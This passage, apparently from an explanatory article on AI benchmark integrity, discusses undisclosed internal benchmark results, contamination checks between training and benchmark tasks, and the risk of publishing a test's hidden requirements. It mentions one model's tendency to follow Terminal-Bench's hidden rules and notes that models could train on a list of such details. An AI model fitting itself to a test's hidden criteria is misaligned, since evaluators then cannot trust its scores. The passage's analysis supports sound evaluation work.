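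Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. This compares two generations directly on tasks that other people can't have seen, as a good test should. But OpenAI didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them, so outsiders can't judge what the 4.6-point difference means.

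Leak checks also need some detail. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark tasks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. It compared only the task descriptions, so it could miss a solution that had leaked without its description. Such a check also isn't meant to rule out practice on tasks of the same general type.

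Publishing a list of the unstated details that tests require would help auditors, but it would also help any model trained on the list. Kimi K3.1 Pro's tendency to follow Terminal-Bench's hidden rules illustrates the risk. Maintainers could give the details to independent auditors while a benchmark is in use and publish them when they retire it. The harness, budget, number of runs and pass-or-fail result for each task reveal far less, so there is little reason to withhold them.
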